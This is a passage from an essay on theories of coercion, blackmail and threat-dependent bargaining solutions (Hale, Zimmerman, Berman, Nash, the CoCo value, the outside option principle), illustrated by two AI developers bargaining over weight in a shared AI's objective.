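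Perhaps that is because drivers have a legal duty to brake. But if coercion means threatening to break a legal duty, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, and nobody could criticise a law for permitting it. In a country with no law against corrupting a competitor's training data, threatening to do so would not be coercion.

If the duty is instead a moral one, Hale thought the reasoning is circular in the way described above. We call the pressure coercive because we already think it unjustified, and then condemn it for being coercive. He preferred to use the word "coercive" without any moral judgment. He also rejected a distinction based on the proposer's motive, because he suspected that people rely on moral judgment to draw that distinction too.

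Hale concluded that a person's income is what others pay that person not to use these weapons. He thought that what economists called the productivity of a worker or a machine really measured how far production would fall if its owner withdrew it. The Nash formula works very similarly. In the running example, A gains as much from being able to wreck B's project as from being able to build its own AI. On Hale's view, A receives both gains in return for its restraint, and both count as coercion.

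Changing who is in charge therefore cannot remove coercion from the bargain. Hale argued that taking a factory from its owner and giving it to public officials or a union would only transfer the power to constrain people. If a public body took over A's chips, B would need that body's consent instead of A's. One can still prefer the public body because of what it would do with that power. Hale thought lawmakers should discuss openly how to distribute such powers and what conditions to attach to their use.

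The philosopher Matt Zwolinski answered Hale in *Are Markets Coercive?*, a 2026 article in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* that he summarises in a post with the same title. People on both the left and the right now use Hale's argument against capitalism. Zwolinski objects that it applies equally well to the human body. The state enforces a law against taking another person's kidney without consent. By Hale's reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney would therefore be coercing the patient who dies without it, and Zwolinski takes this to show that something has gone wrong in the argument.

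Hale has a partial defence. In his examples, the owner uses the power to withhold something as a way to get something else, such as money or labour. Someone who keeps a kidney and asks for nothing isn't trying to make the patient do anything. A better parallel is someone who will give up a kidney only in exchange for the patient's house. Calling that coercion is less absurd, especially in a sense that implies no blame.

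Zwolinski's other criticism is harder to answer. If all bargaining is coercive, the word "coercive" can't help us choose between arrangements, as we need to do in the running example. B wants to know whether sabotage differs from leaving, and Hale's answer is that A can use either one to coerce B.

Zwolinski suggests that we identify coercion without moral premises and then ask how much it matters. It matters more when people have few alternatives, when their vital interests are at stake, and when power is concentrated. A company town does badly on these criteria, while a competitive market with a decent safety net does well. He argues that this explains why competition is better than monopoly, which a purely rights-based view can't explain if the monopolist violates no rights. On these criteria, a chip supplier's demand for a say in B's AI would matter more if B had no other supplier than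 if it had five.

A reader points out under the post, however, that Zwolinski ties coercion to power that institutions back, and no institution backs a robber. No institution backs A's sabotage either, so a mediator would have to widen the definition to use it here. Deciding which interests are vital also requires moral judgment. Kiener observes that defenders of non-moral theories often similarly admit that a value judgment may be necessary to explain when coercion invalidates consent.

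Garnett thinks the two sides have been analysing different things. He accepts that we need rights to identify coercion as a wrong, the kind that can cancel a contract. But coercion can also be something bad in a person's life, subjection to someone else's will, and this doesn't require a violation of rights. In one of his cases, someone deeply in love gives up a religious community because their partner will otherwise end the relationship. The partner is free to leave, yet many people feel this is coercion.

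A's threat to leave could be like that if B depended on A completely. That would be a reason to prefer that B had other possible partners, but it wouldn't entitle B to bargain as though A had no right to leave.

### Three factual baselines

A mediator who follows the non-moral writers can compare a proposal with three factual situations, which can differ from one another: what usually happens, what would have happened without the proposal, and what the recipient would have had if the proposer weren't preventing it.

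Suppose A has lent B chips every month and decided, before any bargaining, to end the loans in order to save money. A then proposes to continue them if B accepts slightly less weight in the AI's objective, a trade B would be glad to make. Compared with what usually happens, B loses its chips by refusing, so the proposal is a threat. But B would have lost them anyway, so compared with what would have happened without the proposal, it is an offer. And as long as B is free to get chips elsewhere, A isn't preventing anything.

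The first two baselines can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose A has never released any data but is about to publish a dataset for free when it learns how badly B needs it. A cancels the release and asks for weight in exchange for the data. This is an offer relative to the usual course of events, since B usually gets no data from A. It is a threat relative to what would have happened without the proposal, since B would have had the dataset for free. The case raises the question Alexander pressed on Zimmerman, which is whether A prevents B from having the dataset or merely declines to provide it.

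The developer corrupts its partner's data every week and proposes to stop for a price. The first two baselines wrongly classify this proposal as merely an offer. Under Zimmerman's conditions it is a coercive offer, because the partner would much prefer clean data and the developer is preventing it from having that. The conditions give the same result for Nozick's slave owner, without any premise about the slave's rights.

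| Proposal | Against what usually happens | Against what would have happened | By what A prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A will continue chip loans it had decided to end | Threat | Offer | Not coercive |
| A will release a dataset it was about to publish for free | Offer | Threat | Disputed |
| A will stop its weekly corruption of B's data | Offer | Offer | Coercive offer |

The choice of baseline also changes A's share of the weight. Zimmerman wasn't writing about bargaining solutions, but a mediator could use his preferred starting situation as the disagreement point. If the weekly corruption does the same damage as the sabotage in the running example, A gets 0.80 of the weight when the disagreement point is the parties' present situation, and 0.65 when it is the fallbacks they would have without the corruption. The moralized approach also gives A 0.65, but it requires deciding what B is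 owed, and this method does not.

Each baseline has practical weaknesses. What usually happens depends on how far back we look, since a month of chip loans might be a habit or an exception. What would have happened without the proposal often depends on A's private plans. B can't easily check those plans, and A has a strong incentive to say it was going to end the loans anyway.

Because baselines are hard to pin down, some non-moral theories drop them or change what they measure. Kiener mentions Scott Anderson's view that one person coerces another by using a large difference in power to limit what the other can do. Serena Olsaretti keeps a baseline but counts only threats that would make people unacceptably worse off, judged by an objective list of needs. On her view, a company that loses some influence over an AI may not be harmed seriously enough to count, but a population that depends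 on the AI for medical care might be.

### A small say for the excluded

Zimmerman's conditions fit a situation that could easily arise between AI developers. Suppose A signs exclusive contracts for every advanced chip on the market. B could have built an AI worth 0.3 to it with chips, but can build nothing without them, so its fallback is zero. A then offers B a tenth of the weight in its AI's objective if B joins A's project.

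B is better off accepting, since 0.1 is more than nothing. A's proposal is an offer whether we compare it with what usually happens in a market that A already controls or with what would happen if A had never sent the invitation. But B would strongly prefer another feasible starting situation, in which suppliers went on selling chips to anyone who could pay, and A's contracts prevent it. So A's offer is coercive in Zimmerman's sense.

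If A's own AI would be worth 0.4 to A with or without the contracts, the Nash formula gives A a share of (1 + 0.4 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.55 when the chip market is open, leaving B with 0.45. The contracts reduce B's fallback to zero, which raises A's share to 0.70 and lowers B's to 0.30. A therefore gains 0.15 from the contracts, as much as from the threat of sabotage in the original example, without threatening anyone. B might get less than 0.30 if A can insist on a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

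A would be making a coercive offer even if it proposed as much as 0.35, because Zimmerman's conditions depend on B's two starting situations and not on the size of the offer. This seems right, since B could have bargained for 0.45 with chips of its own. A third developer that had no part in the contracts and offered B a tenth of the weight in a different project would be like the employer who finds a man already stranded.

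The test is harder to apply when no single party does the blocking. If five large developers each buy a fifth of the chips, none of them alone keeps B out, just as no single employer among many keeps a worker poor. The encyclopedia entry describes two responses. Ann Cudd looks at how the structure of ownership limits people's options, whatever any one owner intends. G. A. Cohen argued that each worker could be free to leave the working class while workers were collectively unfree, because they couldn't all leave. Similarly, any one of a dozen small developers might be able to buy the last chips on the market, but not all twelve. On either view the excluded developers have a complaint, though it is hard to say which of the five large developers should give up weight to meet it.

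A could also block B by lawful means and for a good reason. Suppose A persuades the government to license only developers with certain safeguards, which B doesn't have. B would prefer a world without the licences, that world is feasible, and A helped to prevent it. A's offer of a small say is then coercive even if the law is excellent. If a mediator responded by restoring B's fallback to 0.3, B would gain weight from a project that nobody should have let it run. The finding of coercion still has some use, because A and B can agree that A helped to shut B out even if they disagree about whether B should have been shut out. But they have to settle that second question before they can set the disagreement point.

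Alexander's objection applies to A's finished AI. B would also like a copy, which A could feasibly hand over, and A prevents that by refusing. To keep the refusal from counting as prevention, we could ask what B would have had if A had never existed. The man would never have been on the island without the first employer, but he would still be stranded without the second. Without A, there would be no finished AI to copy, so A prevents nothing by refusing to share it. Chips would still be on the market, so A does prevent B from buying them when it signs the exclusive contracts.

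This repair uses only facts, but it still applies to ordinary purchases. Suppose A bought the same chips because it needed all of them for training. Without A, B could have bought them, so A has prevented B from building an AI just as effectively as before. Hale would have accepted that result. Most people would want to distinguish a developer that buys chips to use them from one that buys them to keep them from B. Since the effect on B is the same, the difference has to lie in A's reasons for buying.

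## Tests that look at the proposer's purpose or at a policy of refusing

Both chip purchases leave B in the same position, so no baseline for B's position can distinguish them. Some writers have stopped looking for the right baseline and instead ask what the proposer can do and why, or what would happen if the recipient had a reputation for refusing.

### Starting from the coercer

In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Anderson argues that philosophers need baselines only because they explain coercion by how the recipient's situation changes. He would rather start from the coercer's power. A gunman can shoot people, and they must avoid being shot if they want to do almost anything else. By adding a demand, he turns that need into a need to hand over a wallet.

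Power also explains why people give in to threats that the threatener would lose by carrying out. Anderson points out that some people can do great harm while losing little themselves, and that victims would be unwise to bet that such people are perfectly rational. In the running example, A would lose 0.1 from sabotage and B would lose 0.4. People seldom get this kind of power by accident. A gunman, for example, has to get a gun, carry it, let people know about it and prepare for the usual countermeasures.

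A police officer who orders the gunman to drop his weapon or be shot uses the same technique. Anderson calls both coercive. He thinks we need a word for the technique because we let the state stop private groups from using it, even when their aims are as good as the state's.

A mediator can use this account to recognise coercion before deciding who owns what, but still needs a separate argument about whether the coercion is justified. Anderson develops the account for force and violence, and only suggests that economic power, which matters most for A and B, is probably among the next most important kinds. The account therefore leaves open whether A coerces B by threatening to leave.

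### What a claim of coercion is for

Berman (2002) argues in *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims* that we make claims about coercion for a moral purpose. According to Garnett, the only purposes Berman recognises are showing that the coercer acted wrongly, that the coerced person is not fully to blame, or that nobody may hold that person to an agreement. On this view, before B accuses A of coercion, it should say which of these it wants to establish.

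That list leaves out the other harm Garnett identifies, subjection to someone else's will. He gives conditions for the kind of subjection that works by rigging a person's options. B is subject to A's will in doing something when:

- B does it because B believes it is the only way to avoid something bad enough to leave no acceptable choice.
- A has acted to get B to do it, by making that belief true or by deceiving B into holding it.
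- A's reasons for wanting B to do it are not simply B's own reasons for doing it.

If B changes route because a bridge is unsafe, B is subject to A's will if A sabotaged the bridge to make B do so, but not if A only warned B of the danger.

Suffering this harm and being wronged can each happen without the other. In one of Garnett's cases, a buyer offers a desperately poor man $1,000 for a kidney. The man is subject to the buyer's will, even if he has no right to the buyer's money. In another, a customs official threatens to seize a rich traveller's tie unless he pays a $100 bribe. The tie would cost $110 to replace, so he pays. The official violates his rights, but the traveller could easily have refused.

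B resembles the poor man if it would collapse without A and A threatens to leave, but it resembles the traveller if A threatens to corrupt a few files that B could restore in an afternoon. Garnett notes that someone with two acceptable offers is subject to neither bidder's will, so a second possible partner would free B from A's will.

### The paradox of blackmail

Suppose a man learns that an acquaintance is cheating on his wife. He may lawfully tell her, and he may lawfully ask the husband for money. But if he threatens to tell her unless the husband pays him $10,000, he commits a crime.

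Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, explains that a threat is normally permissible if the threatened act is permissible, and impermissible if it is not. He calls the permissible kind bargaining and the impermissible kind extortion. Blackmail is an exception because it is an impermissible threat to do something permissible. Legal theorists call this the paradox of blackmail. Sometimes the threatened act is legal but immoral, such as revealing that a man is gay. The rule then explains why the threat is immoral, but not why it is illegal. A threat to tell a wife about her husband's adultery is harder to explain, because many people think it would be morally acceptable to tell her.

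Berman answers that telling the wife can be right or wrong depending on the teller's state of mind. Someone about to cause serious harm ought to think carefully about whether it is justified, and go ahead only if they conclude that it is. An acquaintance who had concluded that the wife ought to know would be unlikely to offer to keep quiet for money, so his offer is evidence that he doesn't believe this and that he would be acting wrongly if he told her. His threat is then wrong for the ordinary reason that it is a threat to do something wrong.

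The evidence can mislead, as in a case Berman imagines where a close friend of the wife has a child who needs an emergency operation. In desperation, the friend demands money from the husband. He refuses, and the friend tells the wife, having believed all along that the wife had a right to know. Berman thinks the friend does nothing wrong by telling her.

A demand can also be evidence of why the person making it would act. Berman compares two threats to reveal that someone is gay. In one, the blackmailer wants a rich miser to donate $1 million to Alzheimer's research. In the other, the blackmailer wants a politician to stop supporting anti-gay legislation. Exposing hypocrisy might be a legitimate reason to reveal the politician's secret, and he would remove that reason by changing his position. The miser's donation has no such connection to his secret.

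This helps with the developer who has broken a safety law. If A says it will report B unless B fixes the problem, the demand fits a concern for safety, though B might still have a duty to answer for what it has already done. If A instead asks for more weight in the AI's objective, meeting that demand makes nobody safer. Berman would object mainly to A's offer to stay silent in exchange for that weight. We often forgive people who keep quiet about a crime out of loyalty or fear, but someone who trades their silence for a benefit has shown neither motive. A's proposal would then be wrong because of what it does to the public, even if B has no complaint of its own.

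### The purpose test

The same reasoning applies to threats that don't involve secrets. Suppose a landowner tells her neighbour that she will build something ugly on her own land, as she has a legal right to do, unless he pays her not to. If she wants the structure, Berman thinks she may give her own wishes more weight than her neighbour's interest in the view. If she values it only as a threat, she has no reason to build it and a reason not to, so both building it and threatening to build it are wrong.

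We can apply a purpose test to A's two proposals by asking whether A would have a reason to carry out each one if it had no hope of changing B's choice. A would still want to build its own AI, which is worth 0.4 to it. Sabotage would lower A's payoff from 0.4 to 0.3, so in this example its only use is to put pressure on B. The test also distinguishes the developer that buys chips for training from the one that buys them so that B can't have them.

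A test of the proposer's purpose is often hard to apply outside examples where we can stipulate everyone's reasons. If the landowner proposes a wind turbine and asks for what it would have saved her in energy costs, Berman sees little reason to suspect her. If she proposes a sculpture, her neighbour might well suspect that she doesn't want it. But perhaps she would enjoy a sculpture as much as a holiday that costs more, and is asking only for the difference. A company's purpose is even less clear, because its engineers may want to build an AI for its own sake while its negotiators want it as leverage.

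Some writers think a bad purpose matters less. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, traces the hardest cases to the intuition behind the doctrine of double effect, that people are culpable if their purpose is to inflict harm, even if they reasonably believe the harm is the lesser evil. Westen thinks lawmakers misapply this intuition when they criminalise blackmail. Similarly, if A has good safety reasons to leave the project, B's complaint that A really wants to frighten B seems weak.

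Another objection is that the test covers too much. In *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail* (1996), Grant Lamond holds that coercive threats are presumptively wrong, though often justified. According to Anderson, Lamond puts the most weight on whether the threatener proposes something *because* the recipient won't like it. Anderson objects that this would include trivial threats, which are merely rude. A mediator need not worry much about those, since a threat to do 0.01 of damage to B, at no cost to A, would raise A's share by only 0.005.

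The test also gives the wrong result for an agent who sincerely wants to harm others, and the same problem arises with AI built to serve everyone.

### Whose decision is it?

In *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017), James Shaw argues that a blackmailer usurps the target's authority to make their own decisions, and that the proposal is wrong because it shows disregard for the target. In one of his examples, Fred rents a flat to Lucy on a monthly lease. He may end the lease at short notice, even for the poor reason that he is a little tired of having her in the building. But suppose he doesn't care what job she has, and tells her he will evict her unless she starts looking for a new one. He is then using his control over the flat to make a decision that belongs to her.

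This also explains why the law can treat the same deal differently depending on who proposes it. If the cheating husband offers money for silence unprompted, he is making his own decision about how to deal with his problem, so nobody has usurped that decision.

The view helps developers distinguish between demands. A may reasonably say it will leave unless the shared AI follows certain rules, because those rules are partly A's business. If A says it will leave unless B fires its head of research or drops an unrelated product, A is using the shared project to run B's company. It is less clear how much weight the view allows A to demand, because A and B each have authority over whether to agree.

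*Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* argues that Shaw's account is incomplete because blackmail agreements are also fraudulent. Even an honest blackmailer still knows the secret after being paid and could demand more. Similarly, A could still sabotage B after B had given up 0.15 of the weight. Anderson adds that giving in can put a coercer in a stronger position in later encounters. So B has to consider what A and any other observers will learn from its answer.

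### Extortion as a game

Decision theorists often describe extortion as a short game. The proposer either leaves things alone, which produces the default outcome, or makes a threat. The recipient gives in or resists, and if the recipient resists, the proposer decides whether to carry out the threat. The game is extortion when:

- The proposer does best if the recipient gives in.
- The proposer would lose by carrying out the threat, compared with backing down or never making it.
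- The recipient does worse than the default by giving in.
- The recipient also does worse than the default if the proposer carries out the threat.

People often threaten to walk away when they haggle. The last condition is supposed to keep these threats from counting as extortion, because walking away only leaves the other person where they were before the haggling began.

In the running example, whether a threat counts as extortion depends on the default. If the default is that A and B work alone, B would get 0.10. Giving in to the threat of sabotage gets B more than that, 0.20, so the third condition fails and the threat isn't extortion. If the default is the deal they would have made without the threat, B would get 0.35, and the sabotage meets every condition. But a hard bargain, in which A demands 0.80 and says it will otherwise leave, also meets every condition. B gets 0.20 by giving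 in and 0.10 by refusing, both less than 0.35, and A would get 0.40 by leaving, less than the 0.65 it could have had.

Negotiators also have reasons to argue about the default. One might say that he doesn't want to attack but can't control his army, or that his president is crazy and needs some concession. He presents the harm as something that will happen by itself unless the other side helps prevent it. A's negotiator could say the same about A's board.

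Sometimes neither side would let the supposed default happen. Suppose one person has food, another has water, and both will die unless they trade. The default could be that both die, or it could be enough trade to keep both alive, since neither would choose to die. Similarly, if two developers would each be ruined without a joint project, it is unclear whether "no deal" is the right default.

A photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures at a high price looks like a blackmailer. If the couple wandered into a shot of something else, the photographer could say that the fee is for giving up a photograph. Suppose no photographer deliberately looks for couples, but those who don't happen to work near popular meeting places go out of business. The surviving photographers all profit from other people's secrets, but none of them planned to, so each would pass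 a purpose test. Competition between AI developers could similarly favour companies that happen to have leverage over their partners.

One response is that agreeing on some default matters more than finding the right one, because people can plan around a default once they know it. This is good advice for developers starting a project together, but it doesn't help a mediator when the parties are already arguing about what the default was.

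### The refusal test

We can avoid choosing a default by asking about the recipient's reputation. People known for giving in to extorters attract more extortion, while people known for trading attract more trade. So a proposal is extortion if the recipient would be better off with a reputation for never accepting proposals of that kind, and trade otherwise.

The test depends on what the proposer would do if it expected a refusal. A threatener acts because it expects the threat to change the recipient's behaviour, so a reputation for refusing can prevent some threats. It can't prevent events that would happen however the recipient responded, such as rain.

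| What A expects from B | What A does | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gives in to threats | Threatens sabotage | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B refuses threats but makes deals | Bargains on the strength of its own AI | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| B refuses every deal | Builds its own AI | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If A knows that B refuses threats, it has no reason to carry out sabotage, which would give it 0.3, when it could get 0.4 by leaving or 0.65 by dropping the threat and bargaining. Refusing threats therefore gets B 0.35 instead of the 0.20 it would get by giving in, so the threat of sabotage counts as extortion. If B refused every deal, A would leave and B would get 0.10 instead of 0.35, so bargaining with someone who could leave counts as trade.

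This gives A the same 0.65 as the approach based on rights, but we didn't need to know A's motives or what B was owed. The test depends instead on whether A knows B's policy and responds to it. Suppose that some developers in A's position would go ahead with sabotage anyway, because they had already bound themselves to it or didn't believe that B would refuse. If this happens with probability *p*, B's policy of refusing is worth

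0.35 × (1 − p) − 0.3 × p = 0.35 − 0.65p

on average. That is better than the 0.20 B gets by giving in as long as *p* is below about 23 per cent. Above that, B does better to pay, even though the sabotage is just as harmful. Surrogate goals, which would redirect threats at something less important, are one proposal for making refusal cheaper.

The test also depends on how we group proposals into kinds. B would like its partners not to insist on 90 per cent of the gains, but it would also like them to settle for 10 per cent. If B had a firm reputation for refusing any share below 0.59, A would do better to accept 0.41 than to leave with 0.4. B would get 0.59 instead of 0.35, so by this reasoning even A's moderate proposal is extortion. To avoid this result, we have to limit the policy to refusing certain kinds of pressure, or add some idea of a fair share. We can use the refusal test to distinguish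 sabotage from leaving, but not to determine how large a share A may demand.

A threat may also be rightful even though its target would benefit from a reputation for refusing. Suppose B owes A damages, but a lawsuit would cost A more than A could recover. If B were known never to settle, A wouldn't sue, so A's threat to sue counts as extortion under the test. Berman considers such a threat permissible if A believes in good faith that its claim is valid. Boycotts during the civil rights movement also count as extortion under some accounts of the default, although the boycotters were demanding fair treatment.

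Conversely, the test can permit a wrong that benefits the wrongdoer even without a deal. Suppose that using B's data without permission would raise the value of A's own AI from 0.2 to 0.4. A would take the data whether or not B refused to bargain, so a reputation for refusing wouldn't protect B. A also wants the data for its own use, so taking it passes the purpose test. Under both tests, A could bargain for 0.65. If the data belongs to B, A gets only 0.55 under the rights-based approach. Similarly, a person who is about to be hit anyway might gladly pay the attacker to hit less hard, but that doesn't make the exchange fair.

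### Taxes, dominant buyers and leverage built in advance

A government threatens to imprison people who don't pay their taxes. The purpose test counts this as a threat because it is meant to change what people do, so anyone who defends taxation has to justify it on other grounds. The refusal test gives different results for one taxpayer and for all taxpayers together. A government will usually imprison a lone refuser to warn everyone else, even if the trial costs more than the tax. One person therefore gains nothing from a reputation for refusing, and the demand counts as trade. If everyone refused, the government couldn't imprison them all, and whether they would be better off depends on what the taxes pay for. The test would then count taxes that fund useful services as trade and taxes that mostly enrich a ruler as extortion.

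Collective refusal is also hard to organise. Anderson observes that the movements led by King and Gandhi could make threats futile only with many participants and after great suffering. Refusing may be disastrous for a member who tries it alone, even if it is the best policy for the group.

A similar problem arises when a supplier asks a dominant buyer for $10.50 per item. Finding and checking another supplier would cost the buyer $1, and no supplier will go below $10, so buying elsewhere would cost at least $11. The buyer refuses anyway and makes sure that other suppliers hear about it. It has a right to shop elsewhere, even if the supplier goes bankrupt. But its refusal fails the purpose test, because it loses at least 50 cents on the item and gains only a reputation for toughness. The result of the refusal test again depends on who is refusing, since suppliers who all held out for $10.50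 might get it, but one who held out alone would lose the sale. A cloud company could treat small developers the same way by turning down a profitable contract to teach the others to accept its terms.

*Blackmailing for Mutual Good* warns that if strategic structure determines what counts as blackmail, "blackmail pervades our lives and our social order". Even if one accepts this, the structure of the game doesn't determine which of these ordinary pressures people should be able to use.

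Timing raises a different problem for the purpose test. Suppose that three years ago A spent heavily on chips and staff for its own AI, planning to use them only as leverage over B. Now that A has them, its own AI is worth 0.4 to it. If talks fail today, A will build that AI because it wants one. The original investment fails the purpose test, but its present use passes.

The result of the refusal test also depends on when B adopts the policy. Refusing to bargain today can't remove A's chips, so B should accept 0.35. But if A had known three years ago that B would give nothing extra for such an investment, A might not have invested, and its fallback would then be zero. If B could still get 0.1 alone, A's share would be (1 + 0 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.45. That would leave B with 0.55, a gain of 0.20 from an early reputation for refusing.

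Judging A by its original purpose could penalise sensible caution. A company that depends on one partner has good reason to build an alternative, if only to protect itself from that partner's demands. We might ask whether A would have made the same investment if it had expected B to bargain fairly. Old budgets and plans could be some evidence, especially if A never hired anyone to run the system. But a company that expected this question could hire a few people and draw up a plan, which would make it hard to distinguish from one that had always wanted its own AI.

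## Bargaining theory: how threats enter a solution and how to keep them out

In his first paper on bargaining, Nash took each party's fallback as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (*Econometrica*, 1953), he let the parties choose their fallbacks, knowing how the choice would affect the deal. A developer that builds up leverage years before the talks behaves much as this later theory predicts.

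### Choosing a threat

Each party first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree. The two threats together determine what each party would get without a deal, and these payoffs are the disagreement point. The parties then settle on the Nash bargaining solution for that disagreement point. Because both anticipate this, each chooses the threat that will get it the best deal, even if it would prefer to carry out a different one.

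If the parties can pass payoffs to each other at a constant rate, as A and B can with weight, A gets half the total plus half the gap between the two fallbacks. The total is fixed, so A wants dA − dB to be as large as possible and B wants it to be as small as possible. This is a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and it has a definite value *v*: the largest gap that A can guarantee however B plays. So

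A's share = (total + v) / 2

B's share = (total − v) / 2

In the running example, B can only work alone. If A threatens to leave, the gap is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If A threatens sabotage, the gap is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A therefore threatens sabotage and gets (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.80.

Now suppose B can threaten something too. It could leak A's unpublished code, which would cost A 0.25 and B 0.05.

| | B works alone | B leaks A's code |
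|---|---|---|
| A leaves | A 0.40, B 0.10 (gap 0.30) | A 0.15, B 0.05 (gap 0.10) |
| A sabotages B | A 0.30, B −0.30 (gap 0.60) | A 0.05, B −0.35 (gap 0.40) |

Whatever the other party does, A can widen the gap by sabotage and B can narrow it by leaking, so both make their threats. *v* is then 0.40, and A's share falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Neither threat is carried out, but B gains 0.10 from being able to hurt A. Each party therefore has a reason to find new ways of hurting the other, and to make sure the other knows about them.

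### The CoCo value

The *cooperative-competitive value*, or CoCo value, gives the same answers by a different method. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) explains it with two hot-dog vendors, who can each park at an airport with 80 customers or at a beach with 200. One makes $3 per customer and the other makes $1. If they park in the same place, they share its customers equally.

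Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they both go there and make $300 and $100. They could make $680 between them if the $3 vendor had the beach to itself and the other went to the airport. To decide how to share this, we split the game into two parts:

- In the cooperative part, both vendors receive half the sum of their payoffs. The best they can do is half of $680, or $340 each.
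- In the competitive part, each vendor receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. Both go to the beach, which is worth $100 to the $3 vendor and −$100 to the other.

Adding the parts gives $440 and $240. The $3 vendor makes $600 at the beach and pays the other vendor $160 to stay away. For A and B, the cooperative part is worth 0.50 to each and the competitive part is worth 0.30 to A, which again gives 0.80 and 0.20.

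This agreement between methods reflects a general result. Kalai and Kalai (2013) point out in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* that all the major solutions in which parties choose their threats coincide when there are two parties, full information and transferable payoffs. These include the solutions of Nash, John Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten.

The vendors' agreement seems fair, perhaps because neither threatens anything unusual. Each would park at the beach anyway if they couldn't agree. A would not sabotage B for its own sake, but the method treats sabotage and parking at the beach alike.

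Kalai and Kalai prove that the CoCo value is the only solution that meets five conditions:

- The parties get the largest total available.
- If one party does better than the other in every possible outcome, its value is higher.
- Adding a constant to a party's payoffs adds the same constant to its value.
- Adding a strategy that only mixes existing ones changes nothing.
- Gaining a strategy never lowers a party's value.

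The last condition, that restricting a party's strategies can't raise its value, is much like one Nash had used. Kalai and Kalai defend it by imagining an arbiter, who should reward people for revealing more options, or at least not punish them, because more options make a larger total possible. This is a good reason to reward A for revealing a better way to train the shared AI, but not for revealing a new way to ruin B's project, which adds nothing to the total.

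Bargaining from threats can leave a party worse off than if nobody had bargained or threatened. Treutlein gives a game in which both players get 3 if each does what is best for itself. One of them can push the other down to −3 by giving up 1 of its own payoff. When they bargain from that threat, the target ends up with 2.5 and the threatener with 4.75. The same could happen to B. If A's sabotage would push B down to −0.6 instead of −0.3, A's share would be 0.95 and B's would be 0.05, which is half of what B could make alone if A did not interfere.

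With more than two players, someone who contributes nothing can still get a share by making threats. *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) extends the theory to any number of players and traces its key idea to Nash's 1953 paper. For every group of players, we find the largest gap the group can force between its own total payoff and everyone else's. To get a player's value, we average the gaps for the groups that include that player, first within each group size and then across sizes.

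Suppose A and B can build an AI worth 1, but only together. C can't help, but can destroy 0.6 of its value at no cost to itself. Alone against A and B, C can force a gap between its payoff and theirs of 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. If C sides with either A or B against the other, neither side can build anything, so the gap is zero. All three together have 1. C's value is therefore (−0.4 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.20, so C gets a fifth of the weight for leaving the project alone. Without the power to damage the AI, C would get (−1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.

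### The outside option principle

All this assumes that the parties can commit to their threats. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, follow the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting that parties can often do so. Like Muthoo, they think B should ignore a threat that A would rather not carry out.

The right disagreement point then depends on why the parties want to agree. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons, impatience and the risk that the talks will break down without either party choosing to end them. As either pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches a Nash bargaining solution, but the disagreement point differs. It is what the parties would get after a breakdown if they fear one, and what they get while still bargaining if they are only impatient. An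 alternative that a party is free to take or leave, like the second buyer in the house sale, is neither of these, and it matters only if it beats the deal the parties would otherwise reach. Economists call this the *outside option principle*.

Suppose A and B take turns making offers, and each round of delay shrinks the value of everything by 1 per cent. The proposer needs to offer the other party only what waiting would be worth to them. Call the proposer's share *x*. If the other party refuses, they can make the next offer and get *x*, which the delay reduces to 0.99*x* in value. So x = 1 − 0.99x, and the proposer gets about 0.503. As the delays get shorter, the split approaches 0.50 each.

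Now suppose that A, after refusing an offer, can walk away and take 0.4. A could get about 0.497 by staying and making a counter-offer, so it would never walk away, and B can ignore the option. If A's option were worth 0.6, B would have to offer 0.6 but would have no reason to offer more.

| A's option, when B's is 0.1 | A's share by Nash's formula | A's share by the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
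| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Economists have often used outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call this naive, and the strategic prediction did well by comparison in their laboratory tests.

The principle rules out the sabotage threat without any moral argument, because A would rather leave or agree than carry it out. But A's ability to build its own AI doesn't raise its share either, even though most people would consider that a fair advantage.

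Like the purpose and refusal tests, the principle can let a wrongful act affect the agreement if the act would benefit the party committing it. If A could build an AI worth 0.6 to A by taking B's data without permission, B would have to give A 0.6. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein list "What is a just agreement?" among the questions to which their theory has only peripheral relevance.

Small changes in the rules can also overturn the result. In the model above, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Avner Shaked studied markets where people make binding deals quickly over the telephone and can leave as soon as the other side refuses their own offer. Such a person can say "this is my final offer", and the other side believes it in some equilibria but not in others. *Bargaining foundations for the outside option principle*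 (2026) studies a seller who can choose which buyer to bargain with, and again finds equilibria that depart from the principle. One condition used to restore it is that the seller doesn't approach a buyer hoping that the negotiations will fail, which is a strong assumption about a developer who has already decided to build alone and is negotiating for show.

A's own AI might also be running during the talks. If A collects value from it every month until the joint project starts, A benefits without leaving the talks. Economists call this an inside option, and it does belong in the disagreement point, because A loses less from delay. A could therefore get 0.65 if its AI is already working, but only 0.50 if it is still a plan.

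### Fallbacks that the parties would really carry out

The outside option principle removes both the sabotage and A's own AI from the calculation. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor has looked for solutions that remove only the threats. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* (2022), he or she complains that the CoCo value encourages everyone to invent nastier ways of hurting each other. Under that value, an option that costs its owner nothing and that the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid is worth $500 in the negotiations.

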